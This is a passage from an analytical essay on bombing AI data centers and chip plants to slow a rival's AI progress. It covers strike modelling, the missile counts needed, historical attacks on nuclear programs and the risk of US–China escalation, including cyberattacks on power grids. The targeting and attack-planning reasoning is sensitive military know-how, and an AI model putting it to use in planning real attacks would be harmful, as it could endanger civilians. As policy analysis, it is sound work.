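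Progress would probably slow after such an attack, because researchers would have far fewer chips for experiments and for running AI assistants. The AI Futures Project's forecast allows for this, but nobody has observed a leading laboratory trying to continue its work with a tenth of its computing power. The three-year limit depends on AI-driven research still improving software very quickly. Bombing would gain more time than the model indicates if better ideas turn out to need large experiments, and less if researchers can find them with few chips.

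### Giving the surviving chips to one project

A government under attack could also change how its companies use their remaining chips. In peacetime, several developers share a country's computing power, and each uses part of its share to serve customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that a single AI company may own 10 to 40 percent of the world's AI chips in data centers. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that a laboratory going at full speed uses half its computing power to make its models more capable.

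Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power, and its leading developer holds 25 of them and uses half, 12.5 units, for that research. An attacker destroys 90 of the 100 units. The government then gives nine of the remaining ten to the developer and tells it to stop serving customers. All nine can now go to research, so the country's most important project has lost only 28 percent of its computing power.

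The strike model includes a version of this response, in which the government gives the leading company 90 percent of the country's surviving computing power and of everything the country builds later, and the company uses all of it for research. If the government does this in the month of the attack, it nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike. After a weaker attack on chip plants alone, the leading project can end up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime, just as a blockade of Taiwan might backfire.

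A real government would find this difficult to do in a month, because it would have to take over chips from competing companies and work out how to use them together. Many would be in smaller or older data centers, since the attacker would have hit the largest sites first. Chips in different places also work less well for training a single large model. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* explains that they must constantly exchange results, so the connections between them become a bottleneck as the distance grows. Surviving chips could still run many separate experiments or thousands of AI research assistants, which need less communication between chips.

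The government would also have to take AI away from everyone else. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that federal agencies and critical infrastructure are becoming so dependent on AI that problems in data centers could cause failures elsewhere. The bombing would hurt companies and public services, and their own government would then hurt them further by taking the AI they had left.

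Concentrating the remaining chips in one project would make that project more productive, but it would then depend on a few sites and networks that an attacker who was prepared to strike again could look for. A government could reduce this danger by spreading the chips out, but that would slow training.

### Dozens of targets

The model's author conservatively estimates that there are several dozen targets, counting both data centers and the chip supply chain. There would be more things to hit than that, since a single site can contain several separate halls, each with its own cooling and power.

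The trend toward very large sites partly helps the attacker. OpenAI's planned Stargate data center would reach 1.2 gigawatts, and Meta's planned site in Louisiana is projected to exceed 2 gigawatts. That is about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Nebraska site, though the comparison is rough because the Nebraska figure counts only power for computers. An attacker would have to hit fewer sites to reach most of a country's chips, but each site would be so valuable that the defender would have good reason to protect it.

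Suppose an attacker has to destroy 30 sites with four buildings each, and each missile has a 70 percent chance of getting through the defenses and disabling its building. One missile per building would leave 36 of the 120 buildings working on average. Two per building would leave about 11, so destroying roughly 90 percent of the buildings would take 240 missiles. If air defenses reduced each missile's chance to 40 percent, the attacker would need five per building, or 600 in total. An attack of this size would look like the start of a general war on radar.

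The Gulf strikes were easy by comparison. Iran is close to the UAE and Bahrain, and it hit commercial buildings that were not designed to withstand an attack. It also did not need to destroy any particular share of the two countries' computing power.

An attacker would need to know which buildings to hit. During the Cold War, military planners kept lists of enemy aircraft, airfields, missile silos and their supporting facilities. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites this as a precedent and describes it as plausible that states will target groups of data centers that train and run military AI. Such a list would be harder to maintain today, because companies rent and move computing power, and satellite images cannot reliably show what it is used for. If the attacker missed the site where the leading project was working, destroying many others might make little difference.

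*AI Sovereignty* also suggests that an adversary could run information campaigns to encourage local opposition to data centers and the power and water projects that supply them. Such campaigns would be slow and easy to deny, and they would affect new construction, which matters more in the long run than existing chips.

### Hardened and dispersed sites

Governments can make such attacks harder by preparing for them, and the UAE has begun to. It had planned a single 10-square-mile campus with 5 gigawatts of capacity. After the Iranian attacks, officials decided the project would probably become a network of data centers spread across the country, according to Reuters' sources. Officials are considering putting some of the centers underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. Air defenses, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling may protect the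 others. G42, the company leading the project, says work is going ahead as planned.

Dispersal makes training less efficient, and building underground takes time and money. A buried data center is also still vulnerable, because it needs electricity from outside and has to get rid of its heat. An attacker that could not reach the chips might hit the power lines or cooling equipment on the surface, which would stop work until the defender repaired them. The chips would survive, so the delay would probably be much shorter than if they had been destroyed.

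Concrete and jamming might have saved Amazon's buildings from Iran's drones, but they would offer less protection against the much heavier weapons of a power such as the United States. Spreading facilities out is more useful against a strong attacker, because it forces the attacker to find and hit more places.

Chip plants are harder to protect than data centers. A government cannot easily split a plant into small sites or move it into a mountain, because chipmaking needs huge clean buildings full of delicate machines. It could stockpile finished chips instead. They would lose value quickly as newer chips came out, but they could keep the leading project growing for some time after an attack on the plants.

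The threat of bombing may cause developers to move. The model's author expects that an attack, even one meant to buy time for safety research, would drive the leading projects into hardened sites under military or intelligence supervision. The attacker would then know less about the projects and find them harder to hit again.

### The unequal positions of the United States and China

China would have the harder task, because most of the American computing power it would need to destroy is across the Pacific and spread over more sites than China's own. China's forces are also much less able to fight at that distance. The model's author considers a Chinese attack on this scale almost infeasible.

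The chip plants in Taiwan are much closer to China and well within range of its missiles. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, suggests that Beijing might look for ways to slow American AI if it decided that the United States was nearing a breakthrough and its own efforts were not enough. Taiwan's plants would be an obvious target. But destroying them would also hurt China's own AI companies, as a blockade would, and would mean bombing an island that China claims and might hope to take over intact.

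Even a successful attack on American data centers would not put China ahead for long. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, which it equates to a lead of one to two years. If the United States had 100 units and China had 10, a strike that destroyed 90 percent of the American total would leave them level. If both kept building on schedule and each added its original total over the next year, the United States would then have 110 units and China would have 20.

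China could keep the AI gap with the United States narrower only by preventing it from rebuilding its data centers, which would require attacking chip plants or continuing to bomb the data centers. The United States would probably strike Chinese data centers in return, and might then regain its lead, with both countries having less computing power than before.

The United States would have fewer Chinese sites to destroy, and it has bombers, submarines and overseas bases to reach them. It can also do much of the damage through export controls, so the main targets for a physical attack would be China's own chip plants and data centers.

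To bomb China's data centers and chip plants, the United States would have to strike the mainland of a nuclear power through modern air defenses, and China would have every reason to rebuild. The United States might also gain less by attacking, because China is already behind. If China took the lead through better software, bombing its data centers would leave that software intact. American leaders would be most tempted to attack after such a breakthrough, when destroying chips would be least likely to undo it.

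## What past attacks on weapons programs achieved

Nobody has yet bombed a country to stop it from developing AI. The nearest precedents are attacks on nuclear programs. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when a state targeted nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons.

Most of these attacks came during wars that had already begun, and their results were often poor. In 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear program, and delayed production by a few months. In the 1991 Gulf War, many American bombs missed Iraq's nuclear sites, and American planners did not know some of the sites existed. Surprise attacks in peacetime are rarer but closer to what a forced halt of AI development would involve.

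### Iraq, 1981

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for nuclear weapons. The raid lasted less than two minutes, destroyed the reactor before it started operating, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

Many politicians consider the raid on Osiraq a success, and former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak said it delayed an Iraqi bomb by up to 15 years. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), the political scientist Dan Reiter argues that it did not substantially delay one.

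One of his reasons is that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms of it. The table shows four estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have produced, and how long it would have taken to make 5 kilograms if nobody had intervened.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
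| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | 1 kg | 5 years |

Iraq would also have had to hide the work. French technicians were at the reactor every day, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent inspectors. To make plutonium for one bomb, Iraqi staff would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. France could have stopped supplying fuel as soon as it noticed. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) describes declassified American documents suggesting that the reactor's European builders had already contained the danger.

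Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, objected that Iraq could keep inspectors out, as it did for a few months in 1980. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed throughout, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

After Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor, Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979. He told Jafar that Iraq needed a weapon to deter Israel. By Reiter's figures, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while Iraqi scientists worked elsewhere in secret. The Soviet intelligence service taught them to disguise and disperse their buildings.

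Using new Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid set off a new, secret weapons program but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The new program was very inefficient, yet within ten years Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. According to USC Dornsife, she described Iraq's effort before the raid as directionless and disorganized, based on her interviews with Iraqi scientists.

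Reiter, by contrast, reports that Saddam ordered a bomb as early as December 1979. His source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom a senior defector called a professional liar. The two scholars disagree about how serious Iraq was about building a bomb before the raid, but both find that it tried much harder afterward.

Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defense of the raid on Osirak the best argued. Tamsett argues that Iraq had no bomb by 1991 because the raid forced it to enrich uranium, which proved too difficult. Reiter answers that Tamsett assumes Osirak could have made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, about three times Israel's own estimate. Iraqi scientists also had not finished designing the weapon, which they would have needed to do whichever material they used.

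Braut-Hegghammer's mixed verdict fits this evidence best. The raid ended the threat from one reactor, and the secret program probably grew partly because of Iraq's long war with Iran. But nobody has shown that the raid gained anything like 15 years. Jafar estimated in 1990 that Iraq's centrifuges would be ready in 1993 or 1994, and that Iraq would have enough uranium for one bomb by then. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait led to the Gulf War and the inspections that followed, which together stopped the program.

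### Syria, 2007

In September 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the east of the country. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoir, which Fuhrmann cites, that the mission would have been militarily easy but that he expected serious political consequences from attacking a sovereign country without warning or a public justification. After the Israeli raid, Syria bulldozed the ruins, and few governments condemned Israel.

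For years Syria denied that the building had been a reactor. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government cooperated with inspectors, and in September 2026 the IAEA confirmed that Assad's government had been building a reactor there. Syria had also failed to declare a plant for making fuel and a site for storing it, according to the Associated Press report *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) that the reactor was nearly complete and could have produced material for nuclear weapons.

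Syria has shown no public sign of starting another reactor, so the delay has lasted 19 years. This is the clearest success on record, but the raid may not be the only cause. Syria also depended on foreign help, and a civil war began there in 2011.

The raid also left the fuel untouched. Inspectors found 73 tons of natural uranium metal in 2026, including 55 tons of fuel rods, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. Syria revealed the store to the IAEA only in July 2026, according to the Vietnamese article *Hàng tấn uranium hé lộ hoạt động hạt nhân bí mật* (Soha, 2026). Israel had bombed the store's entrances soon after Assad fell, so Israeli intelligence already knew about it. According to the same article, it is still unclear whether Syria wanted a weapon, though the reactor had no turbines for generating electricity.

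Syria had little nuclear technology of its own. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer suggested that an attack is most likely to discourage a country new to the technology, which may find rebuilding too expensive or fail to find a supplier. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and its elites have invested too much to give up easily. Braut-Hegghammer warned that attacking Iran, which could enrich its own uranium but seemed undecided about building a weapon, might make it build one sooner.

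### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22 by bombing the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Both countries said they wanted to prevent Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Iran denied wanting one, and the IAEA had found no sign of a systematic program to build one. But Iran had enriched 440.9 kilograms of uranium to 60 percent purity, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

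President Donald Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's program. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile verification* reports that in November 2025 Grossi called the damage devastating and the delay considerable, but warned that a country with Iran's knowledge can rebuild.

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Trump gave the same reason, only eight months after declaring the program destroyed. Nuclear sites were attacked again, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The heaviest fighting ended in April without any agreement on Iran's nuclear work.

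The IAEA circulated a confidential report on November 13, 2026. Two accounts of it, The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* and Weiss's *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (2026), show how much inspectors no longer know about Iran's nuclear program.

| | Before the June 2025 attack | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60 percent | 440.9 kilograms | Amount, condition and location unknown |
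| Less enriched uranium | Under IAEA monitoring | Whereabouts of about 8,600 kilograms unknown |
| Inspectors' access | Almost daily visits | Only the Bushehr power plant, twice in three months |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared on June 12, with a visit due the next day | Never inspected, exact location unconfirmed |

Inspectors cannot say whether Iran has diverted any of this material to a weapon. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly points out that a failure to verify is not evidence of diversion. Satellite images show vehicles near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored its most enriched uranium, but not what they were carrying. There is also no public proof that Iran's leaders have decided for or against building a bomb.

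Iran has hardened its position on inspections. It accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and argues that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

The attacks probably destroyed much of Iran's ability to enrich uranium on a large scale. But enriching uranium to 60 percent is most of the work of making it weapons-grade. If Iran can recover its 440 kilograms of 60 percent uranium, it could finish enriching it in a far smaller plant than the ones it lost. Seventeen months after the first attack, Braut-Hegghammer's warning has not come true as far as anyone can tell. But she also predicted that attacks would drive programs underground and give outsiders a false sense of security, and the loss of inspections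 has made this danger worse.

### Attacks that leaders considered and rejected

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build its own, and Fuhrmann notes that such calls continued in the 1950s.

In mid-1948 the United States had only about 50 atomic bombs, too few for an attack on the Soviet Union to look easy. A military review in May 1949 concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves force a Soviet surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

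American leaders also thought they had more time. The CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Moral objections mattered too. In 1950, a major strategy paper for President Harry Truman rejected preventive war, partly because many Americans would find it repugnant.

The National Security Archive (2001), a research group in Washington, found that President John F. Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing and covert paramilitary operations against China's nuclear program, and discussed military action with officials from Taiwan. The options included using small nuclear weapons against the Chinese plants and sending in Taiwanese saboteurs.

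In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help to stop China's nuclear program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind.

Some American officials doubted that a Chinese bomb would matter enough to justify the risk of an attack. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) describes a government study that predicted the United States would keep its enormous military advantage even if China built long-range missiles. The study recommended no change of policy, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk received it favorably. In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack. China tested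 one a month later.

American analysts had expected the Chinese bomb to contain plutonium, but it contained uranium. A raid based on that expectation might have concentrated on the wrong plant.

The United States came closer to attacking North Korea in 1994, after inspectors found irregularities at its nuclear plants. William Perry, then secretary of defense, later recalled that the government had been prepared to risk a war. Gary Luck, the general commanding American forces in South Korea, feared that even a limited strike would lead to war. Reiter quotes him as warning, "If we pull an Osirak, they will be coming south." Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery, and the Pentagon expected hundreds of thousands of military casualties in the first 90 days of a war.

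Diplomacy provided an alternative to force. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June 1994, and in October North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The agreement stopped plutonium production for eight years without a war, but the freeze ended in 2002 and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

In these three cases, American leaders judged that an attack would fail to end the danger from the rival's program, or that it might start a war worse than living with another nuclear power. The study on China also concluded that a Chinese bomb would shift the balance of power only slightly. People who believe that AI could give a decisive strategic advantage could not conclude the same about a rival's AI.

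### What the statistics show

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compiled every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a state without nuclear weapons. They then tested statistically which conditions made this more likely.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that countries were more likely to attack another country's nuclear program, or consider attacking it, if the two had fought before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests were very different. Another team later reran the analysis with the original data and reproduced the result for past violent conflict almost exactly. This confirms the calculation, but not that the choice of cases or model was right.

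Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation seemed to discourage attacks. Individual cases seem to conflict with this finding. Fuhrmann writes that the United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences, and that India called off a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation.

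The two findings can both be true. Officials usually consider an attack because they are frightened, and may think seriously about the consequences only when the president has to approve the attack. Completed attacks are also rare, so a statistical study may not detect what stopped the ones that were considered but never carried out. The retaliation that Fuhrmann and Kreps studied would have come from countries without nuclear weapons, so their result cannot show that a president would be equally willing to risk retaliation from Beijing.

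A separate statistical analysis, which the Rising Powers Initiative summarizes, found that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to a nuclear weapon and falls sharply once it has one. The analysis covers all attacks, not just those on nuclear facilities. This pattern fits the commitment problem, because a rival has the strongest reason to attack just before the balance of power shifts.

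The United States and China meet some of the conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps identified. They fought each other in Korea, and their interests diverge. China is also autocratic while the United States is a democracy, so by this measure American leaders are more likely than Chinese ones to consider an attack. But China had no nuclear weapons when the United States last considered bombing its weapons program, and it now has hundreds.

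### From reactors to data centers

None of the countries that lost nuclear facilities to these attacks had nuclear weapons. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's main nuclear site in 1991, when Israel probably already had a nuclear arsenal, but the missiles landed far from the site. The closest precedent for attacking a nuclear power's program is from 1969, when the Soviet Union seriously considered bombing Chinese nuclear facilities during border fighting, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier. Its small arsenal did not stop Soviet leaders from considering an attack, but they did not carry it out. The successes in Iraq and Syria are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the United States bombed China.

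Israel also had easy targets. Osirak and al-Kibar were each the most important site in their country's program, so one raid was enough. Iran had several such sites, and after two wars it is still unclear what remains of its program. The American and Chinese AI programs are more like Iran's program than Syria's. They have dozens of important sites, thousands of experts and the ability to rebuild.

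Uranium plants are far easier to recognize than dangerous AI work. They need special equipment and leave traces of uranium, and inspectors can weigh what they produce. Even so, inspectors had to wait until 2026 to see Syria's fuel store and still cannot confirm where Iran's newest enrichment plant is. An attacker looking for a secret AI project should expect to miss more.

How far an attack sets a program back also depends on what survives. Iran has only one stockpile of highly enriched uranium, which it might lose if a tunnel collapsed on it, and replacing it would take time. An AI developer would need only one surviving copy of its model and enough chips to continue.

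Iraq could not easily replace its reactor because France refused to build another. Iraq began secretly designing its own in 1985 but had abandoned the project by 1988. Export controls could similarly deny a country chips, but they would have less effect on a country that makes its own, as China does. Chinese companies also expect to buy new chips every year as a normal commercial product, while a reactor is a rare purchase that takes years to build.

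AI chips also have far more civilian uses than Osirak did. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor, but it had not started operating when Israel bombed it, and Iraqis did not depend on it for electricity or other services. If a country lost most of its AI chips, the disruption would give people who had never cared about AGI a reason to support rebuilding the program or to demand revenge.

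## How a limited attack could become a general war

A president who ordered the bombing of Chinese data centers would be attacking a country that could destroy American cities in return. Israel faced no such danger when it bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. The president might intend to stop after one limited strike, but Chinese leaders would decide how to respond, probably within hours and with poor information. If the conflict escalated, with each side answering the other with a worse attack, the two countries could end up in a general war, fought with most of their armed forces and possibly with nuclear weapons. A Chinese attack on American data centers could escalate in the same way.

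### The first hours

Suppose the United States fired missiles at six data centers in northern and western China. Chinese commanders might see the missiles coming on radar, or might lose their radar, because attackers usually jam or destroy radars to protect their aircraft. Either way, the commanders would not know that the Americans had only six targets.

The location of some data centers would add to the alarm. China has data center hubs in Inner Mongolia and Gansu, and in 2021 researchers studying satellite images found new fields of missile silos in both regions. A cruise missile headed for a data center could look like one headed for the silos, and radar cannot show whether its warhead is nuclear. The United States has a similar problem. Google's Omaha data center is in the same metropolitan area as the headquarters of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces.

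A government that expects to lose its nuclear weapons within the hour has a reason to fire them first. China's leaders should be able to wait for better information, because some of their missiles are on trucks and submarines that would probably survive a surprise attack, and China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. But they would probably send the trucks out of their bases and raise the alert level, which American analysts could mistake for preparations to launch. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis even if the fear was unjustified.

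An American official might reduce the risk of escalation by calling Beijing as the missiles landed to say which sites were targeted and that no more missiles would follow. The timing matters because an earlier call would give the defenders time to prepare, while a delay would leave China to assume the worst. But Beijing might not answer. In February 2023, China declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

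In November 2024 the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) describes the agreement as modest but a basis for discussing further restraint. The person making the decision may still depend on software to sort the warnings. Rendall and colleagues think miscalculation would be especially likely if officials had to handle huge streams of AI-generated data under time pressure.

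### Retaliation against the attacker's own AI

China's most obvious reply to an American attack would be to attack American data centers. Retaliation usually doesn't recover what was lost, but in a race it can restore a country's position relative to its rival. If an attack halved China's computing power, for example, China could restore the original ratio by halving America's. The United States would then want its lead back, and the exchange could continue for as long as either side had something left to hit.

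RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result with game theory. Its simplest model is a prisoner's dilemma played once between the United States and China. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but the model predicts that they will sabotage each other. Adding either the possibility of a preemptive strike or repeated play makes the competition less stable. The result for repeated play is discouraging because repetition often helps players cooperate, but it follows from the payoffs in the model, not from observing governments.

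China would struggle to strike American data centers in return, since most are beyond the reach of its conventional forces. It might use saboteurs or hackers instead, or attack targets within range, such as the American bases in the Asia-Pacific that Hu Xijin suggested. Attacking a base would probably kill soldiers, and could bring Japan into the war if the base were there.

A government can also retaliate mainly for show. After the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran fired 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar, matching the number of heavy bombs the Americans had dropped. Iran warned of the attack beforehand, nobody died, and a ceasefire began the next day. But Iran was far weaker than the United States, and China's leaders might not think a gesture was enough.

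### Retaliation against power grids

Chinese hackers can reach the American mainland more easily than Chinese bombers can, and the power grid is an obvious target. In a July 2026 war game at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, members of Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*).

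Blackouts are hard to contain. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees, a software fault hid the problem from the operators, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. Hackers who wanted to cut power to one state for an evening might leave several without it for days, and people would die in hospitals and overheated homes. The US government would probably judge the attack by those deaths rather than by what the hackers had intended.

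China would have a reason to hold this weapon back, because the threat of a blackout gives Beijing some influence over what the United States does next. Beijing would lose much of that influence after a blackout began and American engineers started closing the routes the hackers used.

Uncertainty about who carried out an attack could also delay a response. A large missile strike would leave little doubt, but Mueller points out in the Perry World House collection that cyberattacks and sabotage may stay hidden, which weakens any threat to punish them. RAND ran seven games in which a Chinese influence campaign inside the United States led to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players, acting as government policymakers, struggled to identify who was responsible in time to respond. Such a delay could give leaders time to calm down, but a president under pressure might retaliate before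 investigators had finished, possibly against the wrong country.

Hidden cyberattacks can also make a state overconfident. Rendall and colleagues describe how one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. Both governments could then go to war expecting to win.

### Damage to military systems

James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, calls the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear military systems "entanglement." It can make a conventional attack look like an attempt to disarm the victim. An attack on a commercial data center could create a similar danger. The US military buys computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, so losing a commercial site could interrupt its supply planning or intelligence analysis. Commanders who suddenly lost these services might conclude that the enemy was blinding them before a larger attack.

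Nuclear launch orders generally travel over separate, protected networks, so destroying a commercial data center should not stop them. But radars and command posts need electricity and communications, which may come through the same substations and cables that serve data centers. An attacker who hit electrical equipment to slow rebuilding would be more likely to damage something the nuclear forces needed.

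The war in Ukraine offers some reassurance that attacks on a country's nuclear forces need not lead to nuclear war. Ukrainian drones hit a Russian early-warning radar in May 2024 and destroyed several bombers capable of carrying nuclear weapons in June 2025. Russia's published policy says that attacks disrupting its nuclear response could be grounds for using nuclear weapons, yet Russia replied with conventional missiles and drones. But Ukraine had no chance of disarming Russia. China might have more reason to fear being disarmed, because its arsenal is much smaller than Russia's and its attacker would be the United States.

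Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend building data centers far from cities, so that an attack on them would kill fewer people. China's remote regions also contain missile silos. It would be safer to keep AI sites away from nuclear ones as well, and to move military work out of the largest commercial data centers. These changes would take years, and a government might prefer to leave civilian and military systems mixed if it thought that mixing them would discourage an attack.

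### Why the victim might not believe in a limited aim

The United States could announce that it only wanted to stop a dangerous AI project and did not intend to seize China's territory or overthrow its government. An attacker planning a much larger war would announce the same thing, so Chinese leaders would learn little from the statement.

China's leaders might believe that an American attack was meant to be limited and still be terrified. If advanced AI can settle which country dominates the other, China could lose its independence by losing the race. Its leaders might therefore see the destruction of a few dozen buildings as a mortal threat, even if American leaders considered it limited.

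Even deliberate restraint is easy to misread. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signaling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. This happened even though nobody in the simulation had bombed anyone's homeland.

A real case from 1999 is slightly more encouraging. During NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States apologized and said it had mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency. The Chinese government rejected this explanation, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China. Yet the government limited its response to diplomatic measures and later accepted compensation. It showed restraint without believing the attacker's explanation,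 although the bombing had not threatened China's position as a great power.

Actions that require a sacrifice would be more convincing than announcements. After the first raid, the United States could bring its bombers home, even though this would make a second raid harder. It could also stop its own most advanced AI work, which would address China's fear directly. It might agree to stop if it had attacked because it feared all superintelligence, but it would not if it had attacked to win the race.

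### Pressure on leaders and the unfinished race

Leaders can ignore a corrupted training run but not explosions that thousands of people have filmed. The Chinese Communist Party takes credit for ending a century of foreign humiliation, so a leader who did nothing after an attack on Chinese soil might fear a backlash from the public and from rivals within the party. An American president would face similar pressure after a strike on Nebraska. Each government could also worry that failing to respond would invite another attack.

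Private concessions can ease this pressure, because neither leader has to admit them. A victim can also exaggerate how much its retaliation achieved, or play down its own losses. Secrecy helps by making these concessions and claims hard for outsiders to check, just as it makes AI projects hard to monitor.

The stakes of the race affect how much risk of general war leaders will accept when they decide whether to retaliate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they count a general war as a loss of 100 and think that retaliation, if it doesn't start one, has an even chance of undoing their loss from the attack. If they count that loss as 10, retaliation is worthwhile only if the chance of general war is below about 5 percent. If they expect the attack to lose them the race, and eventually their state, they might count the loss as 80 and accept a risk of up to 67 percent. The same attack could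 therefore lead to a protest or a war, depending on what the victim thinks it has lost.

An unfinished race also leaves less time for milder responses. A country can usually punish an attacker over several years by restricting trade, arming the attacker's enemies or building up its own forces. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, which models cheating on an agreement to hold back rather than an attack, finds that threats of later punishment deter less as rivals come to believe that AGI is near. The same should apply after an attack. If China thought the United States was a year from AGI, a trade embargo that took five years to hurt would come too late, while missiles and cyberattacks would take effect at once.

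However, a country that still hopes to win the race has reason to avoid a general war, which would destroy its power stations, factories and remaining data centers. If an attack set China back by only a few months, China's best response might be to rebuild and keep going. The attacks least likely to start a general war are therefore also the ones that gain the attacker the least time.

### Having to strike again

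Rebuilding could lead the attacker to strike again. If Chinese workers began replacing chips and repairing cooling systems within weeks, the United States would have to accept a short delay to China's AI development or bomb the sites again. By then China would have moved air defenses to the remaining sites, so the second raid would probably have to hit radars and airfields too. The United States could end up fighting much of the Chinese air force without having decided to.

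Each raid also gives the victim another occasion to retaliate. The table shows how the risk of a general war grows with repeated raids if each raid is equally likely to start one.

| Chance that one raid starts a general war | After 12 monthly raids | After 36 monthly raids |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 30% |
| 5% | 46% | 84% |
| 10% | 72% | 98% |

The risk of a general war would change over time. The first raid might be the most dangerous, because the victim would know least about what was coming. Or the risk might grow as losses and anger mounted on both sides. Repeated strikes can also become routine. Israel bombed targets in Syria hundreds of times during the Syrian civil war without starting a general war, but Syria was too weak to do much in response.

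An attacker could break the cycle of escalation by declaring success after one raid and offering to talk. This would be easier to justify to the public at home if nobody had promised that the raid would end the threat.

### How a Taiwan crisis could join the two disputes

China and the United States are already preparing for a war over Taiwan, and an American attack on Chinese data centers could start one. To bomb the Chinese mainland, the United States would send aircraft, ships and submarines to the western Pacific, as China would expect it to do before intervening over Taiwan. China's leaders might decide that the war over Taiwan had begun and strike the bases in Japan and Guam from which American forces would defend the island. They might also destroy Taiwan's chip plants, because that is the closest they could come to retaliating in kind.

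A crisis over Taiwan could also lead to an attack on data centers. Suppose Chinese warships surround the island in what Beijing calls an exercise, and chip deliveries to American companies stop. American officials would have to consider both the warships and who would lead in AI two years later. China's reasons for wanting Taiwan are older than the AI race, but Washington might see the blockade as a move in that race.

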